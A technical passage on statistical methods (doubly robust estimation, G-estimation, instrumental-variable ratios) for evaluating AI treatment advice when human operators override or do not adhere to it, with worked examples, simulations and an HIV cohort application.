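A case starts with its first prediction. As long as it matches the rule, each change in the prediction adds to its contribution, with a growing weight. Say a child with a fever has a first prediction of 0.60. The officer follows the advice, but the fever persists, and at the second visit the prediction falls to 0.50. If the officer follows the advice again and the child recovers, the contribution is

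$$0.60 + \frac{0.50 - 0.60}{0.80} + \frac{1 - 0.50}{0.64} \approx 1.26.$$

If the officer overrides at the second visit, the last term, which contains the child's final outcome, disappears. The contribution is then 0.475, which still reflects the unfavorable information from the first stage.

According to Wang and Tom, the estimate is correct in large samples if either the probability models or the outcome models are right, at every stage. The outcome models are difficult because their predictions depend on the rule being evaluated, so an analyst searching thousands of candidate rules would have to refit them for each one. Zhang and colleagues take a shortcut and fit the models once, assuming that the best available actions are taken at later stages. This suits rules close to the best one. For a poor rule, the outcome models predict the wrong quantity, so the analyst has to rely on the probability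 models. An organization that wants to know the value of its present AI's advice has only one rule to evaluate and doesn't need the shortcut.

The estimator cannot make up for the final outcomes lost when operators override the advice. If operators override 20% of the advice at every stage, independently of what happened before, 33% of histories ($0.8^5$) follow the advice throughout five stages, and 11% ($0.8^{10}$) follow it throughout ten.

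| Overrides per stage | 2 stages | 5 stages | 10 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 20% | 64% | 33% | 11% |
| 40% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% |

At the 20% override rate, about 107 of 1,000 patients with ten visits each would have no overrides. Their final outcomes would enter the estimate, each with a weight of 9.3. For the other 893, the estimate depends on predictions from the point of the first override.

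The deployed value avoids this problem if a single coin flip per patient decides whether operators see the advice at all ten visits or at none. Operators then see the advice at every visit for half of the patients, however often they override it. With a new flip at each visit, they would see it every time for only one patient in 1,024.

Analysts can also use the estimator to learn rules. For the treated patient who contributed 1.10 above, a model might predict a recovery probability of 0.50 without treatment. The difference, 0.60, is a very noisy estimate of that patient's contrast. Williams, Hoffman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes from Longitudinal Data*, regress such differences on patients' characteristics and treat where the fitted contrast is positive. They work backwards from the last stage. Their application is to weekly decisions about raising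 the dose of buprenorphine-naloxone for opioid addiction, where they report that the learned regime outperformed one that clinicians had defined. (G-estimation, which Spicker and colleagues adapt to nonadherence, is another doubly robust way to estimate contrasts.)

Choosing a rule tolerates more error than measuring its value, because errors that leave the sign of every contrast unchanged lead to the same choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports a two-stage simulation of a home-visiting programme for families, in which an analyst learns score thresholds below which a family gets a visit. When one of the two models was wrong, the doubly robust estimator still found rules close to the best, while the method that relied only on the wrong model did worse. Estimating the chosen rule's value requires a separate sample. The rule that looks best among many probably owes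 some of its lead to luck, which would inflate an estimate made from the data used to choose it.

### Cross-fitting, truncation and effective sample size

A flexible outcome model can fit the recorded outcomes exactly. Every correction is then zero, and the estimator loses its protection against a wrong outcome model. Dudík and colleagues' analysis avoids this by assuming that the outcome model comes from separate data, for example one half of the sample. Cross-fitting keeps this separation but uses every case in the estimate. The analyst splits the cases into several parts, predicts the outcomes in each part with models fitted to the others, and averages over all the cases. Williams and colleagues point out that the doubly robust form allows analysts to use machine-learning models and still obtain valid statistical inference.

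If operators accept a certain kind of advice only 2% of the time, each acceptance has a weight of 50, and one patient's recovery can visibly change the estimate. Analysts often truncate such weights. Truncating them at 10 is equivalent to treating the acceptance probability as 0.10, so the first factor in the bias formula becomes 1 − 0.02/0.10 = 0.80, and 80% of the outcome model's error for these patients goes into the estimate. If the model predicts a 0.55 probability of recovery and the true probability is 0.65, the bias for this group is −0.08. With truncated weighting alone, it would be −0.52. Truncation therefore makes the estimate depend on the outcome model for the patients about whom the operators and the AI disagree most.

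The effective sample size shows how much the weights cost in precision. It is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which equals the number of matching cases when all the weights are equal and is smaller when they differ. Suppose that operators follow the advice for 80% of 900 ordinary patients and for 5% of 100 unusual ones. That gives 720 patients with a weight of 1.25 and 5 with a weight of 20. The effective sample size is 1,000²/3,125 = 320, so these 725 patients are worth only 320 equally weighted ones. Truncating at 10 raises the figure to 555, but the unusual patients then count for half their true share of the population. A high effective sample size is therefore no evidence that an estimate is unbiased.

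### Borrowing from histories that partly match

Si, Stephens and Moodie (2025), in *Information Borrowing from Partially Compatible Trajectories for Estimation of Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, object to reducing a case's weight to zero after a single departure. Their main proposal lets a departing case keep a fraction of its weight. The analyst sets a tolerance $\varepsilon$ for bias, which is shared equally among the stages and shrinks as the sample grows. In their benchmark setting, $\varepsilon = 1/\sqrt{n}$.

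With one stage and 400 cases, the tolerance is 0.05. If operators follow the advice 80% of the time, strict weighting gives a weight of 1.25 to cases where they followed it and zero to cases where they didn't. Under the proposal, cases where they followed it get (1 − 0.05)/0.80 = 1.19 and the rest get 0.05/0.20 = 0.25. This estimates the value of following the advice 95% of the time and doing the opposite 5% of the time. In the running example with random overrides, where treatment adds 0.10 to recovery, the change introduces a bias of −0.005.

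A second proposal applies to rules with a threshold, such as treating HIV patients whose CD4 count (a measure of immune cells) is 350 or lower. It borrows data from patients near the threshold, so a treated patient with a count of 355 is counted as following the rule. The analyst resamples the data to choose how far from the threshold to borrow, since a wider range lowers variance but adds bias. Both methods can include an outcome model, and both remain doubly robust in large samples because the borrowing fades out as the sample grows.

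Si and colleagues tested the methods on simulated HIV patients with two treatment decisions. With 200 patients, the first proposal reduced the variance of the estimated values by about 20% and raised the effective sample size by about 15%. Adding an outcome model helped more than borrowing did:

| Estimator, 200 simulated patients | Average variance | Patients given their best treatment by the learned rule |
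|---|---|---|
| Weighting | 504 | 74.3% |
| Weighting with borrowing | 399 | 76.8% |
| Weighting with an outcome model | 283 | 90.1% |
| All three | 247 | 90.4% |

The window method did less well. In a second simulation, where the value hardly changed with one of the two thresholds, it chose worse rules than strict weighting did. In data from 1,043 participants in an HIV trial, the first proposal increased the effective sample size from 515 to 548 and left the recommended thresholds almost unchanged. The trial assigned treatments at random, so private information could not have affected who received which treatment.

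With these weights, the effective sample size should grow by roughly twice the tolerance, which fits the reported figures: 14% expected and 15% found with 200 patients, and 6% in the trial. The gain is about the same for any number of stages because the stages share one tolerance. For 400 patients with ten decisions each and 20% overrides per stage, borrowing would raise the effective sample size from about 43 to about 47. Borrowing also assumes no unmeasured confounding, as strict weighting does, and the cases it brings back are those that operators chose to override.

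## The corrected estimator, step by step

The value estimator estimates the value of advice from the actions operators took, so it depends on the analyst knowing why they took them. The correction that Spicker and colleagues published in *Biometrics* in 2025 relies instead on differences in what doctors prescribed to similar patients. It estimates the contrast for each history, and the contrast's sign determines the rule. The correction is a modified form of G-estimation, which James Robins introduced in the late 1980s. Vansteelandt and Joffe review the method in *Structural Nested Models and G-estimation* (2014) and regret that applied researchers seldom use it.

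### Ordinary G-estimation

With a single decision, the expected outcome given the history and the action has two parts:

$$E[Y \mid H=h, A=a] = \nu(h) + a\,C(h;\psi).$$

The first part, $\nu(h)$, is the average outcome without treatment, and a formula for it is called a treatment-free model. The second part, the contrast, is added only for treated patients. The analyst chooses a formula for the contrast with unknown coefficients $\psi$, such as $\psi_0 + \psi_1 \times \text{age}$, and estimates them with G-estimation. The treatment-free part affects the predicted outcome but not which action is better, so the analyst needs it only to help estimate the contrast.

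The analyst finds the coefficients by trying candidate values. For each treated patient, the analyst subtracts the treatment benefit implied by those values from the patient's outcome. If the values are right, the result is on average the outcome without treatment, so the average should be the same for treated and untreated patients who share a history.

In the running example with random overrides, the recovery rate is 0.65 among treated patients and 0.55 among untreated patients. Subtracting a candidate contrast of 0.20 from the treated rate gives 0.45, which is below the untreated rate. Subtracting 0.10 gives 0.55, which matches the untreated rate, so the estimate is 0.10.

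With many different histories, the analyst solves an equation that makes this comparison for all of them at once:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(H_i)\,\{A_i - \hat\pi(H_i)\}\,\{Y_i - A_i\,C(H_i;\psi) - \hat\nu(H_i)\} = 0.$$

Here $\hat\pi(H)$ is the modelled probability of treatment given the history. The first factor in braces is positive for treated patients and negative for untreated ones, and it averages to zero within each history if that probability model is right. The second factor is the outcome minus both the supposed benefit of treatment and the predicted treatment-free outcome. The weights $\lambda$ give one equation for each unknown coefficient, and are usually the derivatives of the contrast with respect to those coefficients. For the contrast $\psi_0 + \psi_1 \times \text{age}$, the weights are 1 and age, which give two equations for the two unknowns.

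At the true coefficients, the product of the two factors has an average, for a given history, of

$$\{\pi(h) - \hat\pi(h)\}\{\nu(h) - \hat\nu(h)\}.$$

The errors of two models multiply, as in the value estimator, so the estimate is correct in large samples if either the treatment probabilities or the treatment-free model is right. The contrast formula must be right in both cases. The method also assumes no unmeasured confounding. With informed overrides in the running example, the method gives the same result as the as-treated estimate, 0.2375.

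### Working backwards through the stages

With several stages, the analyst uses backward induction, adjusting each patient's outcome as if the best actions had followed. Statisticians call the adjusted values pseudo-outcomes. Starting from $\tilde V_{K+1} = Y$, they are

$$\tilde V_j = \tilde V_{j+1} + (A_j^{\text{opt}} - A_j)\,C_j(H_j;\hat\psi_j),$$

where $A_j^{\text{opt}}$ is 1 if the estimated contrast is positive and 0 otherwise. A patient who received the better action keeps the same value. For anyone else, the analyst adds back what the worse action cost.

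Wang and Tom work through an example with 500 simulated patients, each measured once before each of two decisions. They estimate the second-stage contrast as 677.83 minus 1.92 times the latest measurement, so the rule is to treat patients whose measurement is below 353. The estimated first-stage contrast is 304.43 minus 1.13 times the first measurement, which puts the threshold at 269. One patient had measurements of 324.65 and 330.79, received treatment both times, and had an outcome of 898.41. The second treatment agreed with the rule, so the value stays at 898.41. The first treatment went against the rule because 324.65 is above 269. The estimated contrast for this patient is about −62.4, so the analyst adds 62.4 and gets a final pseudo-outcome of roughly 960.8. Across all 500 patients, the average final pseudo-outcome is 1,123, compared with an average observed outcome of 999. The difference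 estimates the average gain if every patient followed the learned regime.

### Prescribed, actual and reported treatment

For stage $j$, Spicker and colleagues write $A_j^*$ for the prescribed treatment, $A_j$ for the actual treatment and $A_j^{**}$ for the reported one. The prescribed treatment influences the actual treatment, which influences the reported one.

For an AI recommender, the prescription is the advice on the operator's screen, the actual treatment is what the operator does, and the report is what the log later contains, such as a click on "accept". The AI usually gives the same advice for identical records, so among patients with the same history, only whether that advice is displayed varies. The display Z can therefore replace the prescription $A^*$. This also works when the AI advises against treatment, except that displaying the advice then lowers the probability of treatment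 instead of raising it.

The correction can start from either prescriptions or reports, but reports are harder to work with because the analyst has to model the probability that a patient took a treatment given that the patient reported taking it. This means inferring a cause from its effect, and Spicker and colleagues note that subject experts may find it difficult to say what such a model should contain. Correcting from reports can still be worthwhile. In the simulation where misreported treatments made one error 7 to 15 times as large as it was with the true treatments, the correction reduced it to about one and a half times as large.

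### The corrected equation

Let $H_j^*$ be the history with past prescriptions in place of past treatments, and let

$$\pi_j^*(H_j^*, A_j^*) = P(A_j = 1 \mid H_j^*, A_j^*)$$

be the probability that a patient takes the treatment, given that history and the current prescription. This is the adherence model. Let $\rho_j^*$ be the probability that the doctor prescribes the treatment, given the same history, and $\hat\nu_j^*$ the predicted treatment-free outcome. With each term evaluated for the patient in question, the corrected equation for stage $j$ is

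$$\sum_{\text{patients}} \lambda_j^*\,(A_j^* - \rho_j^*)\,(\tilde V_{j+1} - \hat\nu_j^* - \pi_j^*\,C_j^*) = 0.$$

The corrected estimator differs from the ordinary equation in two main ways. The first factor compares patients by what doctors prescribed, and the second factor uses the probability of treatment instead of the treatment itself.

In the running example with random overrides, operators treat 80% of patients when they see the advice. To test a candidate contrast of 0.10, the analyst subtracts 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08 from the outcome of every patient in the displayed half, treated or not. This subtracts too little from the treated patients and too much from the others, but the average adjustment is correct. The displayed half's mean outcome is then 0.63 − 0.08 = 0.55, the same as the hidden half's.

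The term $C_j^*$ is the average contrast among patients with a given recorded history and prescription who actually take the treatment. If the contrast depends on earlier treatments, the analyst also replaces each of those with its probability. This corrects for errors in the recorded history, which can reverse a rule. In the earlier example, the second treatment helps only patients who took the first, and its contrast is $-0.10 + 0.30A_1$. Suppose again that three quarters of the patients recorded as having had the first treatment skipped it.

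Among patients never prescribed the first treatment, the second lowers recovery by 0.10, so the first coefficient is −0.10. Among those listed as having had the first treatment, the apparent effect of the second is −0.025. Only a quarter of this group actually took the first treatment. To correct for this, the analyst solves $-0.025 = -0.10 + 0.25\,\psi$, which gives $\psi = 0.30$. The second treatment therefore raises recovery by 0.20 among patients who took the first.

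The pseudo-outcomes change in the same way, to

$$\tilde V_j = \tilde V_{j+1} + \{A_j^{\text{opt}} - \pi_j^*(H_j^*,A_j^*)\}\,C_j^*(H_j^*).$$

They are exact if the contrast does not depend on past treatments and approximate if it does. In the same example, the average contrast in the listed group is −0.025, so the analyst's best guess is to withhold the second treatment, which gains nothing. A clinic that knew whether each patient had taken the first treatment would gain 0.05. The preprint by Spicker and colleagues includes an exact version that averages the best result over both possibilities. Spicker and colleagues mostly use the simpler version and report that the approximation made no material difference in their simulations.

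The equation requires variation in how similar patients are handled. Doctors provide it by prescribing different things to similar patients, but a recommender that always displays its advice usually does not. The first factor is then zero for every patient, and any value of $\psi$ solves the equation. An organization that wants to use the correction therefore needs some variation in what operators see, such as the coin flip in the running example.

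### The instrumental-variable ratio

With one stage and no covariates, the corrected estimator reduces to a much older one. Let $q$ be the share of patients whose operators see the advice, and let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the shares treated with and without it. The contrast is a single number $\psi$, and the equation becomes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Z_i - q)\{Y_i - p_{Z_i}\psi - \hat\nu\} = 0.$$

The factors $Z_i - q$ add up to zero, so the constant $\hat\nu$ drops out, which leaves

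$$\hat\psi = \frac{\sum_i (Z_i - q)\,Y_i}{\sum_i (Z_i - q)\,p_{Z_i}}.$$

The top sum equals $nq(1-q)$ times the difference in average outcome between the two groups, and the bottom sum equals $nq(1-q)$ times the difference in treatment rates. Therefore

$$\hat\psi = \frac{\bar Y_{Z=1} - \bar Y_{Z=0}}{p_1 - p_0}.$$

This is the intention-to-treat effect divided by the adherence difference. With random overrides, the ratio is 0.08/0.80 = 0.10, the true effect of always following the advice. (With informed overrides the ratio is 0.14/0.80 = 0.175, which is the average gain among the compliers and not the gain from always following.)

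Applying the same division separately to each kind of patient or treatment corrects the distortions caused by ignoring overrides. Injections have an observed effect of 0.08 and an adherence difference of 0.40, and dividing the first by the second gives a corrected effect of 0.20. Tablets have an observed effect of 0.12 and an adherence difference of 0.80, which gives 0.15 and puts injections back ahead.

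Economists and epidemiologists call the ratio the instrumental-variable estimator. An instrument is something that shifts the action, is unrelated to private information, and affects the outcome only through the action. In *Instruments for Causal Inference*, Hernán and Robins (2006) describe the ratio as the intention-to-treat effect inflated to make up for noncompliance, and show that it is also the solution to one of Robins's structural models for treatment effects. More recently, *Instrumental Variable Methods to Target Hypothetical Estimands With Longitudinal Repeated Measures Data* applies G-estimation to STEP 1, a trial of the drug semaglutide for weight loss, using randomization as the instrument to adjust for patients who stopped adhering. Patients in the placebo group had no access to semaglutide, just as nobody in the hidden half of the running example gets the treatment.

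Dividing by a small adherence difference magnifies any bias in the numerator. Hernán and Robins discuss a study that compared two classes of painkiller by their effect on gastrointestinal bleeding, using each physician's previous prescription as the instrument. The previous prescription shifted the current one by only 0.228, so the ratio multiplied any bias by about 4.4. The study estimated 1.81 fewer bleeds per 100 patients with the newer class of drug. A randomized trial had found 0.47 fewer, and the unadjusted comparison showed 0.10 more. Magnified bias could explain the discrepancy, but so could chance and differences in patients' ages. The same risk applies to an AI whose advice operators rarely follow. If the adherence difference is 0.10, and seeing the advice also raises recovery by 0.01 in some other way, such as by prompting an extra check, the estimate will be 0.10 too high.

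### The three conditions

The first condition is that, once the history and the actual treatment are known, the prescriptions carry no further information about the outcome. In symbols,

$$E[V_{j+1} \mid H_j, A_j, A_1^*, \ldots, A_j^*] = E[V_{j+1} \mid H_j, A_j],$$

where $V_{j+1}$ is the expected outcome if the best actions follow, or $Y$ itself at the last stage. Spicker and colleagues see this as a stronger form of the assumption that each treatment has only one version. It fails if a prescription leads patients to change their lifestyle in ways that the treatment alone would not. For AI advice, it fails if an alert makes an officer watch the patient more closely, whatever the officer then prescribes. In the running example, the condition requires untreated patients to recover equally often in both halves. With random overrides they do, at a rate of 0.55.

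The second condition is that the current prescription does not help to predict the treatment-free outcome, given the recorded history:

$$E[\nu_j \mid H_j^*, A_j^*=1] = E[\nu_j \mid H_j^*, A_j^*=0].$$

Suppose a child never took the first drug. An officer learns this at a second visit, does not record it, and prescribes something stronger because of it. The second prescription is then evidence that the child skipped the first drug, and skipping it may affect recovery. Spicker and colleagues note that this may also violate the assumption of no unmeasured confounding.

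The third condition makes the contrast easier to model. It states that, among patients with the same recorded history and prescription, the average contrast is the same for those who take the treatment as for those who do not:

$$E[C_j \mid H_j^*, A_j^*, A_j=1] = E[C_j \mid H_j^*, A_j^*, A_j=0].$$

The third condition fails when patients who took an earlier treatment are more likely to take the next. Suppose, for the two treatments above, that half the listed patients took the first. The average contrast for the second is then 0.05. If 80% of those who took the first take the second when a doctor prescribes it, but only 20% of the others do, then 80% of the people taking the second treatment had the first. The average contrast among people taking the second is 0.80 × 0.20 − 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.14. An analyst who relied on the third condition would credit the whole group with a gain of 0.14. The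 consistency theorem needs only the first two conditions, but without the third the analyst has to specify directly the average contrast among patients who take the treatment, which Spicker and colleagues concede is not a natural thing to model.

With a single stage, there are no earlier treatments to record incorrectly, so the recorded history is the true history. The second and third conditions therefore hold automatically, and only the first can fail.

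The ratio has another justification, which Hernán and Robins trace to Robins's work of 1989 and 1994. It requires a valid instrument and two assumptions about how the effect of treatment varies. Among treated patients, the average effect must be the same whether or not the operator saw the advice, and the same must hold among untreated patients. This justification doesn't require the first condition above, so operators may, for example, withhold treatment from sicker patients, as long as those patients would benefit from it as much as others. Hernán and Robins expect even these assumptions to fail in many studies, because the unmeasured factors that influence treatment often also change its effect.

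### What double robustness covers

The corrected estimator is doubly robust only with respect to the prescription model and the treatment-free model. Its estimate is correct in large samples if at least one of them is right, provided the adherence model and the contrast model are both right.

| Model | What it describes | Can it be wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription | Probability of each prescription, given the history | Yes, if the treatment-free model is right |
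| Treatment-free | Average outcome without treatment | Yes, if the prescription model is right |
| Adherence | Probability of taking the treatment, given history and prescription | No |
| Contrast | Effect of treatment, given the history | No |

Even if the other models are accurate, they can't correct an error in the adherence model, because the estimator in effect divides by what that model predicts. In the running example, if the true adherence difference is 0.80 but the analyst believes it is 0.90, the estimate will be 0.08/0.90 = 0.089 instead of 0.10.

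A wrong contrast model leads to a misleading average. Suppose a treatment adds 0.20 to recovery in younger patients and 0.05 in older ones, with equal numbers of each, and the adherence difference is 0.90 for the young and 0.50 for the old. An analyst who assumes that everyone benefits equally will estimate

$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.20 + 0.50 \times 0.05}{0.90 + 0.50} \approx 0.146,$$

although the true average is 0.125, because younger patients respond more to the advice and so count for more.

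If an organization decides by coin flip whether to display the advice, it knows the prescription probabilities exactly. Even a very crude treatment-free model is then acceptable, because a better one only makes the estimate more precise. Randomizing the display does not ensure that the adherence and contrast models are correct.

### The procedure

In practice, an analyst takes these steps.

1. Define the prescription and the action at each stage, including what counts as following the advice.
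2. Estimate the adherence model.
3. Model the probability of each prescription, or use the known probability if the display is random.
4. Choose formulas for the contrast and the treatment-free outcome.
5. Solve the corrected equation for the last stage.
6. Compute the pseudo-outcomes, go back one stage, and repeat until the first stage is done.
7. Compute standard errors that allow for the uncertainty in all the models.

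The second step requires information beyond the prescriptions, and Spicker and colleagues describe several ways to get it. The most direct is a validation sample, a subset of patients for whom the analyst has both the prescription and the true treatment. The analyst fits the adherence model to this subset, then estimates the contrast using all patients. The validation sample can also come from a separate, representative group of patients, but the analyst then usually leaves that group out when estimating the contrast.

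Many AI systems log the operator's action in every case, so the validation sample is the whole dataset. Where the log is not enough, people have to check what the operator did. The expert review in the Kenyan trial could serve as a validation sample, but only for consultations that set off a red alert.

If there is no validation sample, the analyst can take adherence rates from published research and adjust the standard errors accordingly. If there are no published rates either, the analyst can repeat the analysis over a range of plausible rates. In the running example with random overrides, the estimate is 0.133 if the adherence difference is assumed to be 0.60, and 0.08 if it is assumed to be 1.00. The estimate is positive throughout this range, so the advice to treat would stand. With covariates or several stages, the rule itself may change with the assumed rate, and repeating the analysis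 shows how much the results depend on unmeasured adherence.

Partial adherence complicates the first step. Si and colleagues mention other recent methods that sort patients into levels of compliance, and Spicker and colleagues extend their own method to more than two treatments by giving each its own contrast and its own adherence probability. But a display that is either on or off isn't always enough to estimate the extra contrasts. If officers follow some of the advice only partly, as they did in Kenya, the effect of displaying it mixes the effects of full and partial treatment. For patients with the same record, the analyst then has one equation with two unknowns. The analyst would need extra assumptions to separate them, for instance that the two effects are the same for all patients while the rate of partial adherence varies.

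The result is the effect of a treatment that the patient actually receives, so an organization that cannot change adherence has to account for it when choosing a rule. *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026), which concerns hepatitis C treatment for patients who also have HIV, warns that rules based on effects under perfect adherence may allocate treatments badly when adherence depends on the treatment. It proposes predicting each patient's adherence to each option, letting the prediction depend on how effective that option would be, and using these predictions to choose treatments.

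### The simulations

Spicker and colleagues tested the correction on simulated patients with two treatment decisions. Each patient has one measurement before each decision, and the measurements average 1. At a measurement of 1, about 89% of patients take the treatment if it is prescribed and about 0.4% take it if it isn't. Patients with higher measurements benefit more from treatment but are less likely to take it when it is prescribed. At a measurement of 2, only about 78% do. An uncorrected analysis therefore understates how quickly the benefit grows with the measurement.

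A learned rule's regret is its average loss in outcome compared with the best possible rule. This regret is then divided by the regret of a rule learned from data in which everyone adhered. A ratio of 1 means nonadherence did not make the learned rule worse. Each figure below comes from 1,000 runs.

| Patients | Corrected, 10% validated | Corrected, 20% validated | Corrected, 50% validated | Corrected, adherence known | Uncorrected |
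|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.29 | 3.04 | 2.94 | 2.91 | 3.08 |
| 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.56 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.89 |
| 5,000 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 2.34 |

With 5,000 patients, the corrected rules are almost as good as rules learned under full adherence, while the uncorrected rules have more than twice the regret. The uncorrected rules' regret relative to the full-adherence rules rises between 1,000 and 5,000 patients, presumably because the full-adherence rules keep improving with more data while the bias from nonadherence remains. In the larger samples, validating more than a tenth of the patients makes little difference.

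With 200 patients, the correction is not clearly worthwhile. A 10% validation sample contains only 20 people, from whom the analyst must estimate three coefficients of the adherence model. The mean squared error for the constant term in the second-stage contrast was 66.1, compared with 2.0 when the analyst validated 20% of patients and 2.6 without correction. Treatment choices were affected much less than the coefficient estimates. At the second stage, the corrected rules still chose the best treatment for 87.6% of patients, slightly more than the 86.4% without correction. At the first stage, they did slightly worse, at 91.5% compared with 93.9%.

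Even the large advantage with 5,000 patients is a ratio of small quantities. The corrected rules chose the best treatment for 99.0% of patients at the first stage and 98.4% at the second, compared with 98.3% and 97.9% for the uncorrected rules. Most patients in the simulation clearly benefit from treatment, so a biased contrast seldom has the wrong sign. The gap was wider in a version of the simulation where taking the first treatment increased the benefit of the second. In that version, with 1,000 patients and 30% validated, the regret ratio was 1.90 with correction and 3.53 without.

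Confidence intervals did less well than the rules. Intervals based on estimated standard errors were roughly right for most coefficients in the two larger samples. Simple bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the patients, sometimes contained the true value less often than they should. A more cautious bootstrap method was reliable but gave wider intervals. Spicker and colleagues recommend further work on the intervals and warn that the usual large-sample theory for standard errors fails if some group of patients has a contrast of exactly zero, because a tiny change in the estimate then changes the best action.

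All these simulations satisfied the method's assumptions. Whether a simulated patient took the treatment depended only on the prescription and the recorded measurement. In an earlier version of the experiment, reported in the preprint by Spicker and colleagues, ordinary G-estimation on the treatments patients actually took was also approximately unbiased. It would have been biased if private information had influenced adherence. The results therefore show that the correction works when private information doesn't influence adherence and the models are correct.

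### The HIV cohort

Spicker and colleagues applied the method to real patients in the Multicenter AIDS Cohort Study, asking when men with HIV should start taking zidovudine (AZT). They considered two successive visits and used the CD4 count at the following visit as the outcome. Of 2,761 men, 57 had an AZT prescription at the first visit and another 90 at the second.

Adherence data covered 220 people. About 90% of those with a prescription were fully adherent. The adherence model used age, blood pressure and CD4 count, and assumed that nobody took AZT without a prescription.

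The estimated regime would start most men on AZT at the first visit, 2,339 with the correction and 2,393 without it. But the two versions recommended different actions for 18.0% of the men at the first visit and 17.3% at the second. No coefficient in either analysis differed significantly from zero.

Spicker and colleagues conclude that even a little nonadherence can greatly affect the estimates. The cohort is weak evidence for this. If 10% of the 147 men with prescriptions did not fully adhere, that is about 15 people, yet the recommendations changed for roughly 500. The corrected estimates were also far less precise than the uncorrected ones. For the coefficient describing how earlier AZT use changes the effect of starting at the second visit, the 95% confidence interval ran from about −18,900 to 188,900, when the highest CD4 count in the data was 2,800. With this much uncertainty, two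 rules could disagree about many patients through noise alone. Men who started at the first visit also had an average CD4 count of 341, compared with 891 among men who never started, so both analyses relied heavily on their models to make the groups comparable.

Spicker and colleagues acknowledge that their adherence data also had weaknesses. They used a questionnaire from October 1998, 12 years after AZT became available, and assumed that adherence had been much the same all along and that the men had reported their own adherence accurately. Most of those who reported nonadherence were still taking some of the drug, so a fuller analysis might separate partial adherence from none. Spicker and colleagues think their specific estimates are unlikely to reflect the drug's real effects, and they offer the analysis as an illustration of the method.

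## Why the correction can fail when operators know more than the model

In the running example, always following the advice would raise recovery by 0.10 over operators alone. With informed overrides, the uncorrected intention-to-treat estimate of this gain is 0.14. For a single decision, the corrected estimator divides 0.14 by the adherence difference of 0.80 and gives 0.175, which is further from the true gain of 0.10.

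### Followed and overridden cases

The figure of 0.175 is the average effect of treatment among the 400 patients, out of 500, whose operators follow the advice. The 100 overridden patients all have the bedside sign, and treatment would have lowered their chance of recovery by 0.20. The effect of treating everyone is the weighted average of the two groups:

0.80 × 0.175 + 0.20 × (−0.20) = 0.10.

Nobody observes how the overridden patients would have done with treatment, so any estimate has to assume something about them. Reading 0.14 as the effect of always following means assuming that treatment would have made no difference to them, while applying the correction means assuming that they would have gained 0.175, like the followed patients. The true effect of treatment on them is −0.20, which is closer to zero than to 0.175, so the correction makes the estimate worse here. In general, if the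 followed patients benefit and nobody gets the treatment without the advice, the correction improves the estimate only when the overridden patients would have gained more than half as much as the followed ones.

The size of the error depends on whom the operators override. The true effect is 0.10 in every row below.

| Advice that operators override | Override rate | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
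| A random fifth | 20% | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| For 40% of patients with the sign | 10% | 0.12 | 0.133 |
| For 80% of patients with the sign | 20% | 0.14 | 0.175 |
| For all patients with the sign | 25% | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Only for patients without the sign | 20% | 0.06 | 0.075 |

The correction is exact when overrides are random, and it still improves the estimate when operators override the wrong patients, as in the last row. It worsens the estimate most when operators are good at spotting the patients whom treatment would harm.

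The error also affects decisions about training. Adding 0.175 to the 0.55 recovery rate under operators alone gives an estimated followed value of 0.725. The deployed value is 0.69, so a manager would expect full compliance to gain 0.035, when it would lose 0.04. The estimate is unattainable, since the best possible use of the record and the sign together gives 0.70. Whenever displaying the advice improves outcomes for patients with a given record, the correction implies that full compliance would do at least as well, so an analyst who relies on it cannot discover that the overrides were worth having.

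The correction also cannot change whether an estimate is positive or negative, because it divides by a positive number. In the variant where 60% of patients have the sign, treating everyone would lower recovery by 0.04, but the uncorrected estimate is +0.056, and the correction raises it to 0.056/0.52, or about +0.108.

Overrides sometimes help in practice. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, cite a review of 53 articles that compared people alone, algorithms alone, and people with algorithmic help. People with help did best in 16 of them, so in those studies their overrides must, on balance, have improved on the advice. An analyst using the correction would probably have ranked the algorithm alone above people with help. But McLaughlin and Spiess also cite a meta-analysis in which people with AI did worse, on average,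 than the better of people alone and AI alone.

### The three conditions under informed overrides

Spicker and colleagues prove that the corrected estimator converges on the average contrast among patients who actually take the treatment. An analyst can read this figure as the average for everyone with the same record only under their condition of equal contrasts, which requires that treated and untreated patients would gain equally from treatment. Informed overrides break this condition, since the contrast here is 0.175 for treated patients and −0.20 for overridden ones. With one decision, the condition would hold if the contrast depended only on the record, because all patients with the same record would then have the same contrast. In the example, the contrast also depends on the sign, which 6% of treated patients and all overridden patients have.

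Another of their conditions requires that, once the analyst knows the history and the action, the display carries no further information about the outcome. The example violates this condition even though displaying the advice affects recovery only by changing the action, because the condition compares observed averages. Untreated patients recover at a rate of 0.40 in the displayed half and 0.55 in the hidden half, although the advice harmed nobody. The two groups contain different kinds of patients, because in the displayed half a patient goes untreated only if an operator saw the sign, while in the hidden half everyone goes untreated.

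This condition on observed averages requires more than the assumption that advice affects outcomes only through the action. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) calls that assumption full mediation. Full mediation concerns each patient separately, and it holds throughout the running example. The condition also requires the untreated patients in the two halves to be comparable, which informed overrides prevent.

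Which of these two conditions fails depends on how the analyst defines the history. If the history contains only the record, every patient has the same average contrast by definition, and the failure is the gap between 0.40 and 0.55. If the history also includes the sign, which the record omits, that gap disappears because untreated patients with the sign recover at a rate of 0.40 in both halves. The failure is then that the contrasts are unequal. The estimate is 0.175 either way.

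The remaining condition is that patients with and without the display would recover equally often if nobody treated them. Assigning the display by coin flip ensures this, and the rate is 0.55 in both groups. The condition can fail if operators choose when to consult the AI. For example, they might open the advice for 80% of patients with the sign and 40% of the others. Without treatment, 0.52 of the patients whose advice they opened would recover, compared with 0.58 of the rest. Even the intention-to-treat comparison would then be biased by −0.06.

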